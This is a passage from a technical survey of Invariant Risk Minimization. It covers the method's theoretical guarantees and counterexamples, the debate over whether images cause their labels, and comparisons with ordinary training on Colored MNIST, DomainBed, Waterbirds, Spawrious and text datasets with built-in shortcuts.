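A learner sees only the training environments, so it also needs a reason to expect that invariance there will extend to $\mathcal{E}_{all}$. Theorem 9 of the 2019 paper gives one for linear models. The label depends on a hidden vector $Z_1$, and the learner observes a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and a second hidden vector $Z_2$:

$$Y^e = Z_1^e \cdot \gamma + \epsilon^e, \qquad X^e = S(Z_1^e, Z_2^e)$$

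The noise $\epsilon^e$ has mean zero and is independent of $Z_1^e$, but $Z_2^e$ may be correlated with both in any way. There must be a matrix $\tilde{S}$ that recovers $Z_1$ from the observed $X$. In the three-variable example, $Z_1$ is $X_1$, $Z_2$ is $X_2$, and $S$ leaves them unmixed.

Let $\Phi$ be a linear representation of rank $r$, and suppose that the training environments satisfy Assumption 8, the diversity condition from the previous section. Then the normal equations

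$$\Phi\, \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\, \Phi^\top w = \Phi\, \mathbb{E}[X^e Y^e]$$

hold in every training environment if and only if $\Phi$ elicits the invariant predictor $\Phi^\top w$ across all environments.

To prove this, replace $Y^e$ by $(\tilde{S}X^e)^\top\gamma + \epsilon^e$. The normal equations become $\Phi q_e = 0$, with

$$q_e = \mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,(\Phi^\top w - \tilde{S}^\top\gamma) - \mathbb{E}[X^e \epsilon^e]$$

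So $\Phi$ must discard the direction $q_e$ for every training environment $e$. By Assumption 8, a representation of rank $r$ can discard all of these directions only if the predictor equals $\tilde{S}^\top\gamma$. The predictor then outputs $Z_1 \cdot \gamma$, the expected label given $Z_1$.

Unlike the guarantees for invariant causal prediction, the theorem does not require named variables, a causal graph or particular kinds of intervention, so $Z_1$ need not be a cause. Suppose $Y$ is Gaussian with variance 1, and $Z$ is an effect of it, equal to $Y$ plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The expected value of $Y$ given $Z$ is $Z/2$, and the prediction error is independent of $Z$. If this holds in every environment, $Z$ meets all the requirements for $Z_1$ although it is an effect. Theorem 9 recovers a stable linear relation, which is causal only if $\mathcal{E}_{all}$ is as rich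 as in Definition 7, where some intervention on $Z$ would break its link with $Y$.

The proof also assumes unlimited data and exact equations. Arjovsky and colleagues expect IRM to return an approximately invariant solution when the data are only approximately invariant, because the IRM objective varies smoothly with the covariances. However, Kamath and colleagues found that slight changes to the environments can leave the zero rule as the only solution. For nonlinear representations, the 2019 paper has no counterpart to Theorem 9.

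### Environments and environmental features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse classification in a model that separates the two kinds of feature explicitly. The label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise. It comes with $d_c$ invariant features $z_c$ and $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$:

$$z_c \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

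Only $\mu_e$ and $\sigma_e$ change between environments. The learner has unlimited data from each of $E$ environments. It sees $x = f(z_c, z_e)$, where $f$ never maps two different combinations of features to the same input. The target is the best classifier that uses all of $z_c$ and none of $z_e$. Its log-odds are a linear function of $z_c$, with weights $2\mu_c/\sigma_c^2$.

When $f$ is linear, the outcome depends on whether there are more environments than environmental features. If $E > d_e$, then every linear representation that satisfies the IRM constraint with a nonzero classifier does not depend on $z_e$, apart from degenerate cases. If $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some representation that uses $z_e$ satisfies the constraint and has a lower risk than the target classifier, and therefore a lower IRM objective.

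This representation uses a direction $p$ of length 1 in which the mean is proportional to the variance in every environment, so that $p^\top\mu_e = \sigma_e^2\tilde{\mu}$ for a constant $\tilde{\mu}$. These equations have enough unknowns to be solved when there are no more environments than environmental features. The best weight on a Gaussian feature of this kind is twice its mean divided by its variance. The best weight on $p^\top z_e$ is therefore $2\tilde{\mu}$ in every environment, so the same classifier is optimal in all of them.

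Take two environmental features with variance 1, and two training environments with means $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$. Each feature separately is more informative in one environment than in the other. But their sum has a mean of 3 in both, so the constraint permits it. Add one invariant feature with mean 1 and variance 1, let the two labels be equally likely, and test in an environment where the environmental means are $(-1, -2)$:

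| Features used | Accuracy in both training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of environmental features | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 6.8% |

All three rows satisfy the constraint, and IRM ranks the last one above the first. A third training environment with means $(1, 1)$ would rule out the sum, because the sum's mean there is 2. An environment with means $(1.5, 1.5)$ would not help, and the theorem excludes degenerate cases like this.

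The second row illustrates another result from the same paper. With too few environments, a classifier that uses none of the invariant features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer mistakes in training than the target classifier, so the solution may not be close to the target.

Rosenfeld and colleagues' condition is weaker than the one in Theorem 9. With ten features of each kind, it requires 11 environments regardless of the number of pixels, whereas Assumption 8 requires 13 for a rank-10 representation. They also prove that fewer environments are not enough, whereas the 2019 paper gave no lower limit. They criticize Theorem 9 for leaving open the rank of the trained representation, on which the required number of environments depends. Their condition is hard to check, since nobody can count the environmental features of a photograph. They expect there to be far more of these features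 than environments.

### A nonlinear predictor that is invariant only near the training data

In a linear model, each new environment removes a degree of freedom from the set of invariant solutions. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that this no longer holds when the representation can be any function. They construct a predictor that is nearly indistinguishable from the right one in training but behaves like ERM in environments far from the training ones.

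The construction relies on the fact that almost all samples from a high-dimensional Gaussian lie at about the same distance from the mean. With 1,000 environmental features $z_e$ of variance 1, that distance is about 32. The construction surrounds the mean of each class in each training environment with a ball whose radius is slightly larger than this. Inside the balls, the representation outputs the invariant features $z_c$, with zeros in place of $z_e$. Outside the balls, it outputs both $z_c$ and $z_e$. The classifier on top has the right weights for $z_c$ and the weights that ERM would give to $z_e$, which have no effect inside the balls because they multiply zeros.

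If the balls have radius $\sqrt{k\,d_e}$ with $k > 1$, the share of training examples outside them is at most

$$p = \exp\!\Big(-\tfrac{d_e}{8}\min\{k-1,\ (k-1)^2\}\Big)$$

For $d_e = 1{,}000$ and $k = 1.5$, this is about $3 \times 10^{-14}$. On all other training examples, the predictor is identical to the target classifier. Its IRM penalty is proportional to $p^2$, because only the examples outside the balls contribute to the gradient, and the penalty squares the gradient. Its advantage in risk over the target classifier also comes from these examples but is proportional to $p$. For a fixed penalty weight and enough environmental features, the advantage can therefore outweigh the penalty.

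If a new environment's means are far from all the training means, almost none of its examples fall inside the balls. With ten training environments and the numbers above, a distance of about 134 is enough for the predictor to match ERM on at least 99.95% of the new examples. If the relation between the environmental features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong on nearly all of them. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to related objectives, including REx's penalty on differences in risk. They conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM in this setting.

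This result proves that such a predictor exists, but it doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. When only one example in 30 trillion lies outside the balls, no realistic dataset contains one, so the IRM objective computed from data has the same value for the constructed predictor and the right one. Which of the two a network resembles then depends on its architecture and training procedure. The same is true of any method that can fit arbitrary functions. In the closing dialogue of the 2019 paper, one speaker concedes that without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work outside the range of its training data, and suggests assuming a simple form for the classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a simple classifier is not enough if the representation beneath it is unrestricted.

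### Guarantees for nonlinear representations

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, obtain a nonlinear guarantee by adding assumptions about how the data arise and by changing the method. Their procedure, called iCaRL, never imposes the IRM constraint. It has three stages:

1. Fit a model that explains each observation $O$ (a picture, for example) as a function of a few hidden variables $X$, plus noise. The model is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that encode observations into hidden variables and decode them again.
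2. Find the hidden variables that are direct causes of $Y$. Two causes of the same label become more dependent once the label is known, so the procedure tests every pair for this pattern.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on those causes. For a new picture, search for the hidden variables that best explain it, then apply the classifier to the causes among them.

Lu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data, the first stage recovers the true hidden variables up to their order and a separate transformation of each one. The final predictor then has the lowest possible worst-case risk. The causal assumptions are that no unobserved variable confounds the system, and that both the process that turns hidden variables into observations and the expected label given its causes are the same in every environment. The statistical assumption is that the distribution of the hidden variables, given the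 label and the environment, belongs to an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussians. The function from hidden variables to observations must also be one-to-one and smooth.

The proof also requires enough distinct combinations of label and environment. If the distribution's sufficient statistics (the quantities that determine its shape) have $k$ dimensions, there must be at least $k + 1$ combinations, and these must shift the distribution in independent ways. Each hidden variable contributes at least two dimensions, so ten hidden variables require at least 21 combinations. Lu and colleagues used ten hidden variables in their experiments on Colored MNIST, which has only four combinations (two labels in two training environments). The theorem therefore cannot explain the good results they report there.

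They also tested a version of the three-variable example in which a random neural network turned $X_1$ and $X_2$ into ten observed numbers. The noise in the effect had a standard deviation of 0.2 or 2 in training and 100 in the test. iCaRL's mean squared error rose from 0.29 in training to 28 in the test, where IRM had an error of 150 and ERM 221. When the ten numbers were linear mixtures of $X_1$ and $X_2$, ERM and IRM had test errors of almost zero and iCaRL had an error of about 1. The theorem guarantees optimal predictions only with unlimited data, and this experiment had 1,000 examples per environment.

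### When there is anything to gain over ERM

When IRM finds the invariant relation, ERM may find it too. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compare how much data each method needs, using a version of IRM that minimizes risk while keeping the IRMv1 penalty below a small tolerance $\tau$. How the two methods compare depends on how the environments differ.

Under covariate shift, ERM and IRM approach the same predictor as data accumulate, and they need similar amounts of data. For instance, if the background of a picture is unrelated to both the animal and the label, both methods learn predictors that don't use the background.

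The methods differ if part of the input is an effect of the label, or if a hidden variable influences both that part and the label. ERM then keeps using the unstable part even with unlimited data. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\tau}$ of the invariant predictor when the number of examples is proportional to $1/\tau^2$. By these bounds, halving the distance takes 16 times as much data. The number of environments must also grow with the complexity of the model, roughly as $n^q$ for $n$ inputs and a polynomial of degree $q$. Ahuja and colleagues tested the theory on four versions of Colored MNIST. IRM did much better than ERM on the three where colour was an effect of the label, shared a hidden cause with it, or both. On the covariate-shift version, neither method was consistently better.

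### Classification and the information bottleneck

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that linear classification requires much stronger limits on how environments differ than linear regression does. Without these limits, generalization to new environments is impossible. Even with them, they find that invariance alone is not enough for generalization when the invariant features contain all the information about the label.

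A small example illustrates both problems. Suppose $X_1$ takes the values $-2$, $-1$, 1 and 2 equally often, and the label is the sign of $X_1$. Classifiers with thresholds at 0 and 0.5 both make no mistakes in any training environment. They disagree about a new example with $X_1 = 0.3$, and the training data give no reason to prefer either. In regression, two distinct values of $X_1$ are enough to fix a straight line everywhere, but classification labels only show which side of the boundary each example is on. One way to avoid the problem is to require overlapping support, meaning that features in new environments only take values that also occurred in training.

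The same example can also include a spurious input $X_2$, equal to $+1$ or $-1$, which matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. The feature $X_1 + 0.3X_2$ always has the same sign as $X_1$ in these environments, so a classifier based on it is perfect in both and therefore satisfies the invariance constraint, even though it uses $X_2$. If $X_2$ falls to $-10$ in a new environment, an example with $X_1 = 2$ gets a score of $-1$ and the wrong label. Invariance excludes $X_2$ only if $X_2$ adds information about the label. Here it adds none because $X_1$ already determines the label, but color does add information in the original Colored MNIST, where a quarter of the labels are wrong.

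An information bottleneck limits how much information the representation may carry about the input. In the example, $X_1$ carries 2 bits. The feature $X_1 + 0.3X_2$ carries about 2.7 bits in the first environment and 2.5 in the second, because it also records $X_2$. Choosing the feature with less information removes $X_2$ without reducing accuracy. Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining such a constraint with invariance corrects key failures when the invariant features determine the label, and keeps the existing guarantees when they do not. But the bottleneck can't identify a spurious feature that is perfectly reliable in all the training environments. If $X_2$ always matched the label, it would carry just 1 bit, and the bottleneck would select it over $X_1$.

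### What causes a label

The theory so far assumes that the causes of the label are well defined. The equations specify them in the three-variable example, but for a photograph labelled "cow", researchers disagree about whether the picture causes the label or the label causes the picture.

The 2019 paper closes with a dialogue between two fictional students, Eric and Irma, that presents both positions. Irma cites the machine-learning researcher Bernhard Schölkopf, who regards recognizing handwritten digits as anticausal because the writer first has a digit in mind, which causes the marks on the paper. Eric replies that the labels in most datasets come from people who looked at the pictures, so the pictures cause the labels. He adds that datasets often combine several annotators' judgements, which makes the label nearly a fixed function of the picture.

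If Eric is right, the relation between the whole picture and its label is the same in every environment, as long as the annotators work in the same way. This is covariate shift, so IRM has no advantage over ERM in theory. Irma accepts that this explains why ERM succeeds in supervised learning, but she still expects trouble if data or network capacity is limited. On this view, the causal features are whatever the annotators responded to. If they guess "cow" whenever a blurry animal stands in a pasture, the grass is one of the causes of the label.

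If the label causes the picture, neither the animal's shape nor the grass is a cause of the label. Under a literal reading of Definition 7, a predictor then can't use anything in the picture. The shape can still be an invariant feature in Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, where it is an effect of the label, but only because the label frequencies in that model never change. Suppose the shape matches the label 75% of the time for both labels. When half the pictures are cows, a cow-like shape means a 75% chance of a cow. When 90% are cows, it means a 96% chance. The shape therefore fails the test in Definition 3, even though labels produce shapes the same way in both cases.

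Lu and colleagues reject both positions in favour of what they call the agnostic hypothesis, in which hidden variables cause both the picture and the label. For the cow, the hidden variable is the animal itself. They describe the usual evidence for the anticausal view, which is that adding unlabelled pictures to a training set often improves accuracy. If pictures caused labels, the distribution of pictures alone should contain no information about how to label them. They also argue against the causal view by pointing out that the learned relation between pictures and labels is often unstable across datasets and easy to fool. This second argument is weaker, because a trained network may be unstable even if the annotators label consistently.

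On the agnostic view, the causal feature is the animal, and a predictor has to infer it from pixels. This inference works in a new environment only if each kind of animal produces the same kinds of picture there as in training. A change of camera can break that condition even if the animals and annotators stay the same.

Colored MNIST avoids the dispute because its causal structure is known. Its makers computed each label from the digit, flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and then chose the colour based on the resulting label, so the digit is a cause of the label and the colour is an effect. Most real datasets don't come with such a description of how they were generated. Irma's examples of likely anticausal problems include predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, and self-supervised learning, which predicts one part of an input from another.

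The same question arises with text. Lopez-Paz argues that a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" is frequent because it is true, and that agreement across independent sources is better evidence of truth than frequency in one. The fact is then a cause of the text, so judging the fact from the text means reasoning from effect to cause. He also notes that for the cross-entropy loss and unrestricted classifiers, the IRM constraint means that the label is independent of the environment given the features, which does not specify a causal direction. Arjovsky and colleagues make a related point about the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature in every experiment, although it is hard to say which of them causes the others.

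Some papers nevertheless present causal recovery as settled. Fokoué's *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that any solution to the IRM problem captures the causal features, given a shared causal model and sufficiently diverse environments. For the proof, it cites "Theorem 1" of the 2019 paper, but that paper has no Theorem 1. The relevant result is Theorem 9, which covers only linear representations, while Fokoué's statement has no such restriction. He also requires the environments to "span the do-distribution", which seems to mean that they jointly cover the possible interventions. If they do, little extrapolation is needed, and Rosenfeld and colleagues expect ERM to perform just as well.

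Fokoué applies the claim to a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from several hospitals, and says that IRM will identify the anatomical features as causal. A neural network trained on data from a few hospitals meets neither the conditions of Theorem 9 nor those of Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear result. This also reverses the direction of causation, since the disease produces the shadow on the X-ray. The anatomical features may well be more stable than a hospital's image resolution, but that would only make them reliable effects of pneumonia.

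## How the method performs in experiments

The guarantees for IRM do not cover an ordinary neural network trained on a few environments, so the evidence about such networks comes from experiments. IRM usually beats ERM by a wide margin when researchers build a shortcut into the data and vary its strength between environments. On benchmarks assembled from existing image collections, it has rarely beaten well-tuned ERM. Researchers disagree about whether this is due to a flaw in the method or in the benchmarks.

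### Colored MNIST

The best-known test is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 the label 0 and the digits 5 to 9 the label 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%.
3. Colour the digit green for a final label of 0 and red for a final label of 1, but swap the colours with a probability that depends on the environment. This probability is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

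Because of the flipped labels, even a model that reads every digit perfectly predicts only 75% of labels correctly. Colour predicts 80% of labels correctly in one training environment and 90% in the other, or 85% on average. When colour and shape point to different labels in the pooled training data, colour is correct about 65% of the time. The most accurate rule for new pictures from the training environments is therefore to follow colour and ignore shape, but that rule is correct only 10% of the time in the test environment.

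| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Always follow the colour | 85% | 10% |
| Always follow the shape | 75% | 75% |

The first three rows are averages over ten runs, and the last two are calculated from the probabilities. ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% that the colour rule alone would give, so the network must also have memorized some of its training pictures. IRM's accuracy is about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test. It still drops about four points from training to test, compared with half a point for the grayscale model, which suggests that IRM relies somewhat on colour.

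Arjovsky and colleagues also compared how often the label was 1 at each level of the network's output across environments. This frequency should not depend on the environment. It varied much less between environments for IRM than for ERM, but it still differed at extreme outputs. The researchers suspect that too few pictures have such outputs for training to detect the difference.

### Recovering known causes in synthetic data

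The 2019 paper's other experiment extends the three-variable example, so the true causal weights are known. The cause and the effect each have ten dimensions, and each of the three training environments contains 1,000 examples. Arjovsky and colleagues tried eight set-ups, which differ in whether a hidden variable influences everything, whether the learner sees the inputs directly or only a scrambled mixture of them, and whether the noise that varies across environments is in the label or in its effects.

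IRM estimated the causal and non-causal weights more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight setups, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the inputs as causes, so it correctly gave little weight to the effects of the target but also missed many of its causes.

The comparison with invariant causal prediction is less informative than it looks because only one of the eight set-ups meets that method's assumptions. Each of the others has a hidden common cause, scrambled inputs or varying noise in the label. The experiment shows that IRM still works under violations that make the older method fail.

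### Choosing the penalty weight

In the synthetic experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the penalty weight $\lambda$ by cross-validation on one of the three training environments, so no test data influenced it. For Colored MNIST, they don't report how they chose the weight or the stopping point. Selecting for accuracy in the training environments is very unlikely to have led them to IRM, because ERM scores almost 17 points higher there.

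Two of IRM's four inventors made the choice of settings central to a large comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a common set of code for testing methods on data from unseen environments. It includes seven image datasets, among them Colored MNIST, photographs from several collections, and drawings and paintings of the same kinds of object. Each environment takes a turn as the test environment. Every method gets the same network and the same number of randomly drawn settings, and one of three rules picks the winner:

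- *Training-domain validation* picks the model with the best accuracy on held-out data from the training environments.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains on all but one of the training environments and measures accuracy on the one left out.
- *Test-domain validation* uses labelled data from the test environment, which a real developer would not have.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method without a selection rule is incomplete. Their results for ERM and IRM show how much the choice of rule matters. In the table, "reversed colours" is the Colored MNIST environment in which colour is misleading 90% of the time.

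| Selection rule | ERM, reversed colours | IRM, reversed colours | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.2% | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| Test-domain validation | 28.7% | 58.5% | 68.7% | 66.9% |

When selection relies on the training environments, IRM does no better than the colour rule on the problem designed to show its strength. If selection can use test labels, IRM beats ERM on that problem by 30 points. IRM's average over the seven datasets is lower than ERM's under either selection rule. In the first row, most of that difference comes from DomainNet, the largest dataset, on which IRM scored 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. No method in the comparison beat ERM's average by more than about one point.

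Leaving out one training environment for validation is the natural compromise, but it needs more environments than many datasets have. Colored MNIST has only two environments besides the test environment with reversed colours. If one is used for validation, only one remains for training, and the invariance constraint can't exclude colour with a single environment. A fair choice of $\lambda$ therefore needs at least four environments, with two for training, one for validation and one for the test.

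The size of the penalty is not a reliable guide to test accuracy either. In Colored MNIST experiments by Yoshida and Slavakis, IRMv1's training penalty was close to zero for the last 50 passes through the data, but its test accuracy was lower than that of their two variants, where the same penalty stayed higher.

### Batch size and the test environment

*What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang et al., 2023) covers seven existing IRM variants and seven datasets. Earlier experiments had mostly used very large batches, often the whole training set at each step. Zhang and colleagues found that small batches gave better results, and that special techniques for large-batch training did not make up the difference. The IRMv1 objective is not convex, so the randomness of small batches may help training escape poor solutions. Some published comparisons therefore probably understate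 how well IRM can perform.

A single test environment can give a false impression of invariance. Consider a classifier for Colored MNIST that uses only colour and reverses the association found in training, treating green as a sign of label 1. It is right 15% of the time in training and 90% of the time in the test, where it beats the best possible invariant classifier by 15 points. No sensible training method would produce this classifier, but selecting models by test accuracy can favour those that rely slightly on the reversed association.

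Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at many strengths of the link between colour and label, and reporting the gap between the best and worst accuracy along with the average. If a classifier uses colour in either direction, its accuracy changes with the strength of the link, so there is a gap that a classifier using only shape would not have.

### Recent benchmarks

Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) tested ERM and IRMv1 on four image datasets with a standard network, ResNet-18. Colored FashionMNIST replaces the digits of Colored MNIST with clothing. PACS contains photographs, cartoons, sketches and paintings, and VLCS combines four collections of photographs. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, used a larger network, ResNet-50. Their datasets were Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and Spawrious, which contains synthetic pictures of dog breeds against different backgrounds.

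| Dataset | Year of study | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2025 | 30.9% | 64.7% |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 2025 | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| PACS | 2025 | 76.7% | 75.5% |
| VLCS | 2025 | 57.7% | 58.4% |
| Colored MNIST | 2026 | 33.0% | 65.1% |
| Waterbirds | 2026 | 62.9% | 89.2% |
| Spawrious, easy version | 2026 | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Spawrious, hard version | 2026 | 77.4% | 64.7% |

In the 2025 study, IRMv1's average accuracy over the four datasets is 68.2%, compared with 48.4% for ERM. All of that advantage comes from the two coloured datasets. On the other two, PACS and VLCS, ERM averages 67.2% and IRMv1 67.0%. Calibration follows the same pattern. The average gap between confidence and accuracy on Colored MNIST was 58 points with ERM and 10 with IRMv1, but on PACS and VLCS it was slightly larger with IRMv1.

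Yoshida and Slavakis also selected models differently for the two kinds of dataset, using labelled test data for the coloured datasets and held-out training data for the others. They set the penalty weight $\lambda$ to one million for the coloured datasets and to 1 for the others. The comparison therefore shows how well IRMv1 handles a colour shortcut when models are selected on test data, and the PACS result is only weak evidence of how it performs with a strong penalty. The ERM models for the coloured datasets were also selected on test data, which may be why ERM's score on Colored MNIST is well above the 17.1% of the original experiment.

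The gain on Waterbirds is hard to attribute to the IRM penalty, because much of it may come from the sampling or from an unusually weak baseline. Medina and colleagues sampled at random from the pooled data for ERM but drew equally from each environment for IRM. Four other methods with the same equal sampling, including domain-adversarial training, did slightly better than IRM, averaging 89.6% to 90.8%. ERM's accuracy on its worst group was only 23.7%, with a standard deviation of 21 points between runs, whereas Creager and colleagues measured 60.3% for ERM on their version of Waterbirds.

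In the hard version of Spawrious, each group of dog breeds appears with several backgrounds in training, and the groups swap backgrounds in the test. Although this is a shift in a spurious feature, IRM did much worse than ERM, with 35.2% accuracy on the worst group compared with 54.9% for ERM. The other methods that sampled equally from each environment mostly stayed close to ERM, so equal sampling is unlikely to explain the difference.

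Yoshida and Slavakis also measured how IRMv1's accuracy depends on how much the environments differ, using a version of the three-variable example with five causes and five effects. The two environments differed in how noisy the effects were. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 in one and 2 in the other, the mean squared error in the causal weights was 0.49. When the second standard deviation was 0.6, the error rose to 1.42. This is worse than ignoring the causes altogether, because the true causal weights are all 1 and setting them to zero would have given an error of 1.

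A study from the drilling industry used a more realistic selection procedure. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) predicted stick-slip, a damaging vibration of the drill bit, from surface measurements, treating each well as an environment. They tuned the network on wells left out of training and tested it on three wells from two other fields. For IRM, they tried five penalty weights from 0.01 to 1,000 and kept 1, which had the lowest prediction error.

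IRM improved on the baseline by 8%, and domain-adversarial training improved on it by 10%. Yahia and colleagues tuned most settings on the adversarial model and then reused them for IRM, so this difference may partly reflect the tuning. The experiment is evidence that IRM can help on data without an artificial shortcut, although three test wells are a small sample.

### Shortcuts in text

Earlier tests of IRM on text had mixed results. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them from 2021. On WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts, IRM had no consistent advantage over ordinary training. In a study of predicting whether one sentence follows from another, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but more when researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

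Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether the origin of a shortcut affects IRM's ability to remove it. They used three tasks, which were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, the topic of a news article, and whether a film description belonged to a romance or a thriller. In each task, they created a shortcut in three ways:

- *From the label.* They inserted a marker word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words like "the" and "of". The marker agreed with the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other.
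- *From a hidden common cause.* A hidden variable influenced the label and also determined the marker word. The marker misreported the hidden variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other.
- *From selection.* They inserted nothing but chose which texts to include. For example, 70% of the reviews in one environment and 90% in the other fitted the pattern that helpful reviews have high star ratings.

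The test data reversed each shortcut completely. The table gives test accuracy for ERM and then IRM.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News topics | Film genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | 11.7% → 67.2% | 41.7% → 79.8% | 14.7% → 72.8% |
| A hidden common cause | 50.1% → 63.8% | 24.4% → 69.9% | 62.2% → 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% → 72.1% | 75.6% → 83.6% | 20.9% → 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. On new data from the training environments, it did worse in all nine, by 2 to 12 points. Even small differences between the environments helped, and larger ones usually helped more. In the film task, the label causes the text, since the genre shapes the description. IRM still worked there, as theory allows when the labels are equally common in every environment. Grunenwald and colleagues kept the labels balanced throughout, so they did not test a change in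 label frequencies.

The evidence for shortcuts with a hidden common cause is less secure than it appears from the table. The same paper also reports test accuracies from its search for a penalty weight, at four levels of label noise. In those results, ERM outperforms IRM on this kind of shortcut in all three tasks, at every noise level and penalty weight. For example, with 20% label noise on the news task, ERM scores 81.4% and IRM at most 78.3%. The paper nevertheless describes IRM as consistently better in that search and does not explain the discrepancy. In both sets of results, IRM greatly reduces reliance on shortcuts that come from the label, except on the news task without label noise, where IRM with the chosen penalty weight does worse than ERM.

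Grunenwald and colleagues selected the penalty weight of 100 by accuracy on the shifted data. It was the best or nearly the best of four weights in 31 of 48 combinations of task, shortcut, noise and strength. The weight probably matters less for label-based shortcuts on the book reviews, where IRM scored between 63% and 69% at all four weights. However, the experiments do not show that a developer without shifted data would find a suitable weight.

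#### Gender and actors' names

Two further experiments used cues that already carry meaning. One started from short biographies in which a person's gender is correlated with their profession. Grunenwald and colleagues took ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse, and resampled the biographies so that gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other. In the test, everyone belonged to the minority gender for their profession. IRM raised accuracy on all ten pairs, from an average of 43.4% to 78.8%.

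The improvement was larger for pairs of similar professions (44 points) than for dissimilar ones (27 points). ERM relied more on gender when the job descriptions were harder to tell apart. For attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

The correlation between gender and profession occurs naturally, but its strength in this experiment is artificial. Grunenwald and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels, because the biographies otherwise predict the profession so well that gender adds little. In a single run with six professions, ERM alone reached 70.6% after the reversal, and only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue.

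The other experiment put actors' names into film reviews. Morgan Freeman's name appeared in positive reviews and Adam Sandler's in negative ones, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The network had probably learned associations with both names before this training. The table gives accuracy on the original reviews and on versions with a helpful or misleading name.

| Review | ERM | IRM, λ = 100 |
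|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| Helpful name | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| Misleading name | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM reduces the effect of the names but loses four points on reviews with no inserted name. Across all test reviews, its accuracy is 70.4%, compared with 73.9% for ERM. A much weaker penalty, with $\lambda = 10$, raises overall accuracy to 74.5%, slightly above ERM, but leaves most of the reliance on the names in place.

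Averaging also makes the network trained with the strong penalty look closer to invariant than it is. Adding Morgan Freeman's name to negative reviews still lowers accuracy by about 15 points, while adding Adam Sandler's name to positive ones raises it by about 5, because the network has learned to treat Sandler's name as a sign of a positive review, the reverse of its association in training. The drop and the rise partly cancel in the average.

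### Benchmarks without the relevant shift

IRM outperforms ERM on datasets with built-in shortcuts but not on collections such as PACS. This could mean that IRM works only on artificial problems. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) instead argue that most popular benchmarks do not contain shifts in spurious correlations large enough to matter, so removing such correlations cannot improve the score.

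When researchers train many models and compare each one's accuracy on familiar data with its accuracy on shifted data, the two rise together on many benchmarks. The model that is best in the training environments is also best elsewhere. This pattern is called accuracy on the line. Salaudeen and colleagues derive conditions under which a benchmark can be used to detect reliance on a spurious feature, and show that a strong positive correlation between the two accuracies should not appear under these conditions. They find this correlation in most of the leading benchmarks.

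On a benchmark with accuracy on the line, changes that improve training accuracy also tend to improve test accuracy. This favors ERM, which optimizes training accuracy most directly. Colored MNIST and the nine text experiments show the opposite pattern. On Colored MNIST, ERM is far ahead in training and far behind in the test. On such data, relying on the shortcut lowers a model's accuracy after the shift.

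DomainBed's averages are therefore weak evidence against invariance in settings where shortcuts reverse. IRM may still fail in those settings, as the hard version of Spawrious illustrates. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they keep only the benchmarks on which ERM fails. If most shifts that developers meet resemble those in the discarded benchmarks, ERM is the better default, and the case for IRM is limited to the fewer situations where a cue is likely to become unreliable.

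### Causal features compared with all features

Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested the premise behind IRM more directly in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*. They took 16 prediction tasks, each with several environments, from tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The columns have names, so they could use existing knowledge to decide which were causes of the target. They chose a cautious set of causes and a wider set of arguable ones, then trained models on each set and on all the columns.

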